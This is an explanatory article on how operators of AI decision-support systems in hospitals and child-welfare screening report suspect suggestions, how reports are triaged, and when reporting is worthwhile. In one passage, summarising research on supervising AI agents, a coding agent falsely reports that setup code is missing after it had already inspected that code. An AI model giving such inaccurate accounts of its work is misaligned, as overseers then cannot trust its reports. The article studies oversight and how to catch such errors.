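# Error reports from the people who use AI decision support: when to flag a suspect suggestion, who should receive the report, and how it changes the system

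## What an error report on AI advice is and where it can go

Decision-support systems advise a person who then decides. A hospital may use one to flag patients who might be getting worse, and a child-welfare hotline may use one to score incoming calls. The operator is the person who receives the advice, although in the EU's AI Act the word refers to companies in the supply chain. A suggestion is any advice the system gives the operator, such as a score, an alert, a diagnosis or a draft. An error report is a message in which an operator tells someone able to investigate that a suggestion was or may have been wrong. The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

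### One alert, from doubt to reply

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described one suspect suggestion in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough to clear a large volume of fluid, which could have built up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

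The Scientific American story describes a doubt and a decision about a patient but mentions no error report. If Hart had filed one at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, it would have gone through a procedure described in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Duke's ordinary form for safety events has a flag for AI involvement. If a report has this flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, where they work with the two people accountable for the tool, its clinical owner and its model owner.

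Their first job is triage, an initial review to decide whether a report shows a system fault, a data fault, a user's mistake or a reasonable disagreement. Hart's case could have been any of these. The model may score dialysis patients too high. The woman's electronic record may not have listed her dialysis. The charge nurse may have read a warning about sepsis as an order for fluids, which counts as a user's mistake even if the protocol encouraged that reading. Or two competent nurses may have weighed the same risks differently. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. A report blaming it would then have been a false report, meaning an error report about a correct suggestion. It would still have been useful if it led someone to add a dialysis check to the protocol.

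The repair depends on what caused the error. A missing entry calls for a better data feed, while a misread alert calls for clearer wording or user training. Retraining, which means updating a model's parameters on new data, suits only some faults in the model itself. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which investigators reproduce the error, test the components separately to find which one caused it, and only then consider retraining or redesign. Investigators also check that the new model does no worse on existing data.

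The nurse described Hart's case as a near miss, meaning an error caught before it did harm. Near misses are easy to leave unreported because nobody was hurt. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to record them anyway, because they often outnumber harmful events and expose the same weaknesses.

The last step is a reply to the reporter, who otherwise never learns whether their doubt was justified. Hospitals often skip this step. A midwife interviewed for *Beyond the report*, a study of incident reporting in maternity services, had filed many reports with recommendations and said, "I don't ever recall getting any response back from that". Staff in the same study said that seeing results was a strong reason to report.

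### Overriding, reporting and stopping

Hart's refusal and the doctor's order were an override, a decision that departs from the system's suggestion. An override applies to one case and can happen without anyone being told that the system may be faulty. The next dialysis patient with low blood pressure may set off the same alert and the same order.

It seems common for people to override AI advice without reporting it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that drafts doctors' notes of consultations. Doctors in a large US hospital system could comment on any draft, and did so for 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93 percent). The comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, one of whom sent 151. The largest group of safety-related comments concerned medication, including wrong names and doses. The other 415 doctors may have had nothing to report or,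 as Dai and colleagues point out, may have corrected the drafts without telling anyone.

People also report errors in suggestions they did not override. Sometimes they notice the error only after someone has acted on the suggestion, and sometimes they are not allowed to override it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one. Nurses in that position can follow the policy and still report how often the alerts are false.

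Stopping use of a system requires no error report, but it removes the system from every case, including those it would have got right. UC Davis Health piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs, and then chose not to adopt it, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score built into a widely used records system, after nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. This fits the nurses' reports about the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues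 did not test whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and that alone could explain why a higher share of them set off alerts.

Pausing a system also doesn't fix it. Balendran and colleagues warn that a hospital may disable a system without trying to correct it, disrupting work that depends on it. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow before anyone needs to switch a tool off.

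Correcting an AI output, suspending the tool and reporting the problem are often done by different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a radiology example in which the radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The EU AI Act also lists overriding an output and halting the system as separate abilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

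Operators can only report errors they notice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can keep them from noticing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-generated scores beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly where the AI's score was wrong, among experienced readers as well as novices. A radiologist who has accepted a wrong score has no reason to report it. Error reports therefore probably over-represent suggestions that looked odd and miss many that looked plausible, so a system may draw few reports because its errors are convincing.

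### Why one report is rarely enough

A faulty rule or a skewed model can repeat its error on every patient who fits the same conditions, wherever the same version runs, whereas a nurse who misreads a chart usually affects one patient and can talk the mistake through with a colleague. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* makes this point about hospital AI and adds that many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. Each operator may also see the fault only once and put it down to chance.

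A fault can be hard to spot when reports of it are scattered across hospitals. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault affects 300 patients spread evenly over ten hospitals, and one case in a hundred leads to a report. That yields three reports on average. If exactly three arrive, the chance that they come from three different hospitals is 9/10 × 8/10, or 72 percent. Each of those hospitals then has a single report, and only someone who reads all three can see a pattern.

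Repetition also makes faults easier to investigate and fix. Investigators can often rerun the same input and reproduce the fault, which they cannot do with a tired nurse's mistake, and one correction can reach every site. Language models are harder to test this way because the same input can produce different outputs.

### Who can receive the report

The recipient is the person or body the operator sends the report to. No recipient knows the case closely, can see what happens at other sites, and can also change the software.

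| Recipient | What it can see | What it can change | Why an operator might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's supervisor | The case, the staff and local working habits | Training, extra checks, local practice | The supervisor also judges the operator's work |
| The deployer's own AI or safety team | Reports from all departments, patient records, local settings | Local settings and protocols; it can usually pause the system | Long forms, and earlier reports that got no answer |
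| The provider | The software's design and complaints from other customers | The software itself, including retraining | Confidential data, no direct channel, or doubt that a seller will admit fault |
| A regulator | Reports on many providers' products, within its legal remit | It can press for a correction or recall but does not repair the software | Uncertainty about whether the event counts and how to file it |
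| An independent reporting body | Reports from many deployers about many products | Nothing directly; it can investigate and publish warnings | It cannot order a repair, and the employer may object to outside reports |

Supervisors are the easiest people to reach, but staff may find it hardest to report an error to them. *Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* summarises research on hospital incidents in general, which found that staff feared repercussions because leadership reviews most reports directly. In a survey of 251 critical-care nurses in seven Iranian hospitals, included in the review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 49 percent had experienced an error, and 71 percent had not reported it. Sending the report to a safety team helps only if that team is separate from management. *Handling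 Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* notes that the people who handle reports are often unit managers with many other duties.

Usually only the provider can repair a purchased model, but a report does not guarantee a response. Outside researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18 percent of all hospital patients. According to *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, publishing these findings did not itself oblige the maker or the hospitals to respond by any set date. The maker later replaced the model.

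Regulators and independent bodies can pool reports across providers, regardless of the companies' separate legal duties, but they have trouble getting the reports. Many hospital AI tools fall outside the remit of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an official at Pennsylvania's state reporting system said in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that the system had received few reports involving AI. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, has expanded its free, confidential problem-reporting channel to cover AI. It investigates each submission, tells the submitter what it found, and sends hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The confidentiality partly addresses the fear that keeps operators from writing to a supervisor.

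### What a usable report contains

If a user reports only that "the AI was wrong", the recipient has almost nothing to work on, whatever threshold the organisation sets for reporting. An investigator needs six things.

- The input, meaning the data the system had at that moment. Without it nobody can rerun the case or tell a faulty model from a faulty record. In Hart's case the crucial entry is whether the record showed dialysis.
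- The suggestion, in its exact wording or score. Without it the investigator cannot tell a system's error from an operator's misreading.
- The software version. Without it, testers may run a newer release in which the fault has disappeared, and nobody can work out which other sites are exposed.
- The time. Without it the investigator cannot find the right log entry, or check whether the error followed an update or a broken data feed.
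- What the operator expected, and why. Without the reasons ("she has a dialysis catheter"), triage cannot separate an error from a disagreement.
- What the operator and others then did, and what happened to the patient. Without this nobody can tell a near miss from an injury, or find patients who need follow-up.

Software could automatically attach the input, suggestion, version and time to a report, but people have to explain the operator's reasons and what happened at the bedside. Balendran and colleagues warn that automatic logs may lack this context, which makes errors harder to reproduce. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-down button as an early warning. It can show that complaints about a tool are rising, but someone must then ask the operators why.

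Existing records are often worse than this list implies. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database. Every one lacked the location of the event, 32 percent lacked the date, and 73 percent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Manufacturers who tried to fill the gaps afterwards often failed. One wrote that it lacked the information to investigate because the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. The category on the form is a poor substitute for a description. Two of the reports were labeled "death", but neither account linked the death to the device.

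The public AI Incident Database eventually recorded Hart's alert as *Incident 1374*, based on the magazine account. The episode had happened "a few years" earlier, so the database's editors used the article's publication date, 17 February 2026, as the incident date. They listed the developer of the sepsis model as unknown. Without the actual date or the developer's name, an outside investigator cannot establish which version of the model produced the alert or whether any hospital still runs it.

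## When a doubt is worth reporting

Operators have to decide whether to report a suspect suggestion before anyone knows whether it was wrong. If they wait for proof, many errors will go unreported, because the later test result or the matching complaint from another ward often never reaches them. But the recipient may not keep up if they report every doubt. Decision theory provides a way to set a threshold between these extremes.

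### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the suggestion is wrong, as the operator judges it at the time. Let B be the net benefit of reporting a real error, after subtracting the time people spend writing and investigating the report. Let C be the cost of a false report, which is mostly the time of the person who writes it and the person who reviews it. A report gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth sending when

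pB > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a false report wastes 20 minutes of staff time and a report of a real error saves 60. Reporting is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20/(20 + 60), or 25 percent, so the operator should sometimes report a suggestion that is probably right. At that threshold, an operator will raise three false alarms for every real error, on average, and the 60 minutes saved will equal the 60 wasted. This calculation leaves out injuries. Where an error could hurt someone, the benefit of reporting it is much larger and the threshold much lower.

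The threshold for overriding a suggestion is separate from the threshold for reporting it, because the gains and losses of an override fall on the current case. If following a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one would do equal harm, the operator should override only when the probability that the suggestion is wrong (p) is above 50 percent. In that case, an operator who puts p at 35 percent should follow the suggestion and report it. The override threshold changes when the harms are unequal. Hart had reason to refuse the fluids even if the alert was probably right, because they were dangerous for a dialysis patient and there was an alternative.

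Whether to stop using a system depends on a different probability, the chance that the system does worse than its replacement across all the cases it handles. A hospital can be certain that one suggestion was wrong and still do better by keeping a system that is right 19 times in 20. It can also reasonably pause a system over a single unconfirmed report if the suspected fault could kill someone and the replacement is nearly as good.

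### Two kinds of experience

Operators have no direct way to read off p. They can estimate it from two things they may know, how often the system is wrong and how often they themselves feel a doubt like this one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the doubt = odds before the doubt × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before any doubt is considered, that a suggestion is wrong. Operators estimate them from experience of the system's record. If 5 percent of its suggestions are wrong, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often an operator doubts a wrong suggestion as a right one, and it depends on the operator's experience of the work. An expert who doubts 50 percent of wrong suggestions and 5 percent of right ones has a ratio of 10. A novice who doubts 30 percent of wrong suggestions and 10 percent of right ones has a ratio of 3.

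The expert's doubt raises the odds that the suggestion is wrong from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. The novice's doubt raises them to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Both probabilities are below one half because correct suggestions are so common that even a good judge's doubts fall mostly on them. With a threshold of 25 percent, only the expert should report.

The answer changes if the fault will recur. Suppose a report would also prevent three repeats, saving another 60 minutes each time. B is then 240, the threshold falls to 20/260, or 7.7 percent, and both operators should report. Since software tends to repeat its errors, this second calculation will often be more realistic.

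### Several doubts about one fault

Suppose three novices at different hospitals each doubt a suggestion that comes from the same rule, so the three suggestions are either all wrong or all right. The chance that the rule is faulty starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each independent doubt triples the odds, so one doubt raises the chance to about 14 percent and three raise it to about 59 percent. Someone who receives all three reports can therefore know more than any one of the novices. But if each novice applies the 25 percent threshold to their own doubt, the recipient gets no reports. An organisation that wants the pooled knowledge has to ask for reports that would not be worth sending alone.

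The recipient also needs to know how many operators saw the rule's output and had no doubts. At the novices' rates, each operator without doubts multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If three novices out of ten had doubts and seven had none, the probability is only about 20 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the doubts are independent, meaning that one novice's doubt doesn't make another's more likely, whether the rule is sound or faulty. Novices who learned the same mistaken rule of thumb will all doubt the same correct suggestion. If their doubts always coincide, three reports carry no more information than one, and the probability stays at 14 percent.

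People who share a blind spot can also all miss a real error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to rate educational videos, one of which placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the study's AI system caught the mistake. If the system had approved the video, someone receiving error reports might have taken the lack of any from the twelve raters as strong confirmation that the video was correct.

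Operators can also share a weakness with the system. If a radiologist and a model both misread the same blurred image, their agreement adds little evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, cites a 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists neglected this overlap between their own information and the AI's prediction.

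### Do operators know the record?

The calculation assumes that operators know roughly how often the system is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people learn this. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right chatbot 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent.

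So an operator may use a system for a long time and learn little about its track record. Staff need to find out which suggestions were wrong, and a reply to each error report is one of the few ways to tell them. A general warning may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others, but the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly.

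An AI's track record can also go out of date. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice suddenly dropped. The players' performance fell sharply and only partly recovered over the next ten trials. An operator who learned the AI's record before a software update may similarly misjudge the new version.

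### Do experts have better doubts?

In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI advice and compared the effects by level of training. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in about half the readings. Wrong estimates cut junior residents' accuracy in choosing the next step from 77.3 to 45.3 percent, but advanced residents' accuracy only from 90.7 to 89.3 percent.

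The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate, which comes closer to measuring doubt. The advanced group's median rating was 5 out of 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior group's medians were 4 and 3. The juniors' doubts were therefore much weaker evidence of an error.

Experience offered less protection in the older mammography experiment with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct but the next forty were less accurate, and even an expert can miss errors after learning to expect none.

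Training in AI is a poor substitute for experience of the work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received advice with errors in three of six cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received sound advice.

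Experts' advantage may come partly from how they check the AI's work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* and found that experts more often broke the task into parts and reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially.

Experts also reject good advice, and the likelihood ratio depends on these false alarms as much as on catches. Someone who doubts everything catches every error but has a likelihood ratio of one, so their doubt doesn't help tell wrong suggestions from correct ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors sometimes turned down correct AI suggestions that novices accepted. Liu found a similar trade-off in an art task, where the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

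Even experts can be wrong when they doubt an AI's suggestion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from images, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They disagreed with the AI and rejected its recommendation in 104 cases, and were right in 33 of them, or 32 percent. Professor-level ear specialists were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

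Most of these rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, but they would have done better as error reports. The AI was wrong every time the clinician was right, and sometimes both may have been wrong, so at least 32 percent of the reports would have identified real AI errors, which is above the 25 percent threshold in the example. The junior residents' 17 percent might not meet that threshold, but it would meet the 7.7 percent threshold for a recurring fault. The next section covers a test from the daily work of experienced hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

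### Noticing an error without acting on it

Dong and colleagues measured doubt separately from decisions. Their system, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored twelve videos on their own. In a second round, they saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some AI scores with false ones that differed by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

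The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores the AI had got right. Experts gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2 to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4.4. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29 percent of those two points off and 55 percent of those four points off.

About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were false, and a disagreement pointed to a real error 59 percent of the time. If only 5 percent had been false, that figure would have been about 19 percent. A hospital whose system had the lower error rate would therefore expect far too many of its reports to be right if it relied on the 59 percent figure.

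The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21 percent of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct score. Leaving a rating alone was often sensible, since the expert had already judged the video independently and could ignore a bad AI score. But because the two rates were so close, a log of revisions would have helped very little in finding the AI's errors. The separate question about agreement was far more informative. This is good evidence for asking operators directly about suspect suggestions instead of inferring errors from their decisions.

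Errors were easier to spot and report in the test than they are in most workplaces. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and every expert had to rate every score. A nurse who has to stop other work to open a form will probably record fewer such doubts.

### Do earlier errors predict later ones?

So far we have assumed that the system's error rate is constant, but errors may come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing about earlier incidents improves predictions of later ones. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, so the errors were mistaken actions and claims rather than mistaken advice to an operator. In one session, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a piece of setup was missing,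 although it had already inspected the code that contained it.

Yan and colleagues fitted pairs of statistical models to records of such work. Both models in a pair used background information, such as the age of the session, but only one also used the history of incidents. In that model, each incident raised the predicted error rate, and the effect then faded. The researchers compared the models on data they had not used to fit either one.

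History improved error prediction in both datasets. Across 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, it improved predictions of when errors would happen and of which type by 15.3 nats, a unit of logarithmic probability (90 percent interval 6.1 to 25.2). A forecaster would gain roughly the same amount by giving each incident a third more probability. The other dataset had 9,017 decisions from benchmark tasks, 270 of which contained a failure, and the gain was 4.2 nats per thousand decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

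The evidence is still thin. Only eight of the 78 coding sessions had more than one error, and on an earlier, smaller test set the 95 percent interval for the gain included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that a hard task can produce several errors without one causing the next.

An operator can use the pattern without knowing its cause. If the system's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent after a recent error, the probability that a suggestion is wrong when a novice doubts it would rise from 14 to 25 percent, reaching the threshold in the first example. It would therefore make sense to show operators recent confirmed errors beside a new suggestion, though no one tested this in these studies.

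### Triggers a protocol can state in advance

Few operators will calculate odds during a shift. The people who write the protocol can do this beforehand and list triggers, the conditions under which operators are expected to file a report.

| Trigger | Effect on the calculation | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a known fact | Raises p sharply | A reviewer can check it quickly | Misses errors that no known fact contradicts |
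| Departure from comparable past cases | Raises p somewhat | Can reveal a change after an update | Unusual cases set it off, and novices have few cases to compare |
| Repetition | Raises p and B | Points to a shared fault | Comes only after several errors, which one operator may never see together |
| Severity | Raises B and leaves p unchanged | Puts dangerous errors first | Gives no evidence that the suggestion is wrong |
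| Plain unease | Raises p a little, and more for experts | Can catch errors nobody foresaw | Produces many false reports with little for a reviewer to check |

A suggestion that conflicts with a known fact is almost always worth reporting. If such conflicts are a hundred times more common with wrong suggestions than with right ones, a single conflict raises the probability that the suggestion is wrong from 5 to 84 percent. Even a novice can spot one, since a person can see that a patient has a dialysis catheter without knowing how the model scores sepsis. If the fact turns out to be mistaken, the report has still uncovered an error in the data.

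Severity justifies a report only when the operator also has some doubt about the suggestion. If catching a dangerous error is worth 1,000 minutes, the reporting threshold falls to about 2 percent, which is below the system's ordinary error rate of 5 percent. Operators who followed the rule literally would then report nearly every suggestion where an error would be dangerous. A routine second check of those suggestions would work better.

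A vague sense that something is wrong is the hardest reason for reporting to defend, but a protocol that excluded it would catch only the kinds of error its writers had imagined. Experts in the EduPanel study could disagree without naming a broken rule, and their ratings were still informative. Novices' unease is less reliable. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, found that students felt more influenced by the AI when it changed their diagnoses, whether their accuracy improved or worsened.

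The way a system presents its advice can also help people recognise when to doubt it. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal online posts by choosing the law each post broke. Some saw a single AI recommendation with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the arguments chose more accurately, particularly when the mistaken law was close to the right one or too broad. Such errors seldom contradict a known fact, so they would not meet the strongest trigger in the table.

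### How low to set the threshold

The main argument for a low threshold is that a false report does limited harm, while an unreported fault can go on doing harm. Operators also tend to report too little, because they spend the time filling in the form while most of the benefit goes to patients and colleagues elsewhere. A protocol should therefore ask for more reports than operators would choose to send.

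However, reviewers have limited time, and a false report does more harm when it keeps them from a real one. Suppose a group of experts and a group of novices each handle 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong. At the rates in the earlier example, the experts send 25 reports of real errors and about 48 false ones, and the novices send 15 and 95. If only the experts reported, reviewers with time for 40 reports, picked at random, would find about 14 real errors. Adding the novices' reports would reduce that to about nine.

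Yan and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation of a human supervising an AI agent. As the cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the best policy their method found cut the time under human control from 76 to 14 percent in runs that began under AI control. Incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. The result illustrates how a higher cost of review can make it sensible to let more errors through. It cannot show that human checking reduces errors, because the simulation assumed this.

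The capacity objection is strongest when reviewers must treat every report alike. If they can put reports that state a factual conflict first and group those about the same rule, novices' reports need not displace experts'. A flag that takes two minutes to send and sort is worth having at a much lower probability of a real error than a 20-minute investigation. Reviewers can then investigate only when one strong reason, or several independent flags, raises that probability above 25 percent. Mistaken flags from trainees do little harm at that stage, though they matter more if developers use them to retrain the model.

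## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: staff who overrode wrong scores

In August 2016, staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began seeing a risk score for each call about a child. A software fault made many of the scores wrong, and the county did not fix it until February 2019. Staff often made sound decisions anyway, but there is no public evidence that those decisions helped anyone find the fault.

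### How a call becomes an investigation

The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records such as earlier welfare cases, jail bookings and mental-health services. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), explains that the first version predicted how likely a court was to remove each child from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to call about the child again within two years if it did not. The software turned each prediction into a number from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest number for any child in the call.

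A call screener talks to the caller, searches county records and runs the tool. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by a consulting firm the county hired. If a child's score for removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool's first version added a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate after giving a written reason. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated 61 percent of flagged calls and 31 percent of calls with low scores.

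The county should expect some of these overrides even when the tool works, so an override alone is weak evidence of a fault. Staff can have good reasons to override a correct score, because the score is a forecast based largely on a family's history and the caller may be describing something that happened that morning.

### A fault that hid family histories

The model used counts and yes-or-no facts about each family, such as earlier contact with child welfare. When the software looked these up during a call, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with a long history of contact could appear to have none.

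The county's list of technical lessons includes a likely cause of the zeros, though the county does not explicitly connect the two. Programmers had written some variables to search the tables where data ends up, but during a call the data is still in temporary tables. Before launch, researchers had tested the tool on historical data, which was already in its final place, so the test could not have exposed this kind of fault.

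*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. For each call, the researchers had the score that staff saw, the decision, and a score recalculated later from corrected data. The fault had accidentally created a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have planted false scores in real reports of child abuse. Staff could still open the correct records. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, two calls that both showed a 13 would have had the same chance of investigation, even if one should have shown an 18.

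The recalculated score is an imperfect benchmark. Some inputs differed only because the case had since changed, for example when staff had identified a different perpetrator. The score is also a model's forecast, so a high recalculated score doesn't establish that a child was in danger.

In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted the errors in 10,946 calls. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22 percent of calls, and was too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent. Most errors were small, with only 10 percent of scores off by more than five points. An input wrongly recorded as zero usually made a family look safer. But receiving public benefits lowered some families' scores, so a missing benefits record may have raised them.

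Even small errors could remove a flag, as the counts from Fogliato and colleagues show.

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 calls | 1,958 calls |
| Recalculated score did not call for a flag | 41 calls | 8,056 calls |

The flag was therefore missing from 69 percent of the calls that should have had one.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

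De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 calls, excluding those where the law required an investigation or one was already open. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations tended to support these decisions. Caseworkers, who could not see the score, accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. When a call should have been flagged, staff investigated at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

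The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged calls and 57 percent of those with a mistaken flag. The lower rate suggests that staff corrected some mistakes, but if the later count is a guide, it is based on only about 40 calls. Fogliato and colleagues found that calls with a mistaken flag led to an investigation more often than other calls that did not deserve one, though the sample was too small to be sure. The extra steps needed to reject a flag may have led some staff to accept it.

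The gap between 60 and 30 percent probably overstates how much staff were correcting, because the fault did not affect calls at random. When Fogliato and colleagues compared calls with the same recalculated score, those that had displayed too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of investigation. If staff had only been correcting the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The families with low displayed scores were probably at greater risk in ways the model did not capture. Among families investigated, those with low displayed scores had about 2.8 times the odds of being offered services or having a case reopened. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not check how staff had treated similar families before the tool existed.

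The decisions also don't show whether anyone noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who never looked at the score, and relied on the caller and the records, would produce much the same pattern. Three screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they had formed their recommendation before running the tool. Staff as a whole did not ignore it, since investigations rose from 65 to 77 percent of the calls that deserved a flag after the tool was launched. But a screener who makes a good decision when the score is wrong may not have doubted the score, and so would have no error to report.

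### New staff compensated as well as veterans

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 76 screeners by experience. Eleven were seniors who had handled at least 300 calls before the tool launched and at least 300 after. Sixteen were juniors who started after the launch, and the remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff. Juniors followed the score slightly more closely than seniors. Among otherwise similar calls, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors.

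Junior staff compensated for the fault as well as senior staff did. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed score and the correct score for 14,475 calls, of which 12,981 displayed no flag. Among these 12,981, calls with a score that was too low were more likely to be investigated than calls with a correct score of the same value. The increase was 13.8 percentage points for senior staff, 14.8 for junior staff and 14.0 for temporary staff. Each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, so a small difference between the groups could have gone undetected. Across all 14,475 calls, staff reacted less to scores that were too high, which lowered the chance of an investigation by about 4 points. Such errors may be harder to spot, or staff may prefer to investigate when in doubt.

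In the radiology experiment described earlier, by contrast, advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than juniors did. The results may differ because the residents had to judge what a set of findings meant, while a new screener only had to open a record to see that a family had a history. Supervisors also reviewed every screening recommendation, so new screeners did not decide alone.

### Scores that staff set aside

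*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from a tool similar to Allegheny's. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and discounted those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the tool's reliance on old records and lack of context. The researchers found only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a score.

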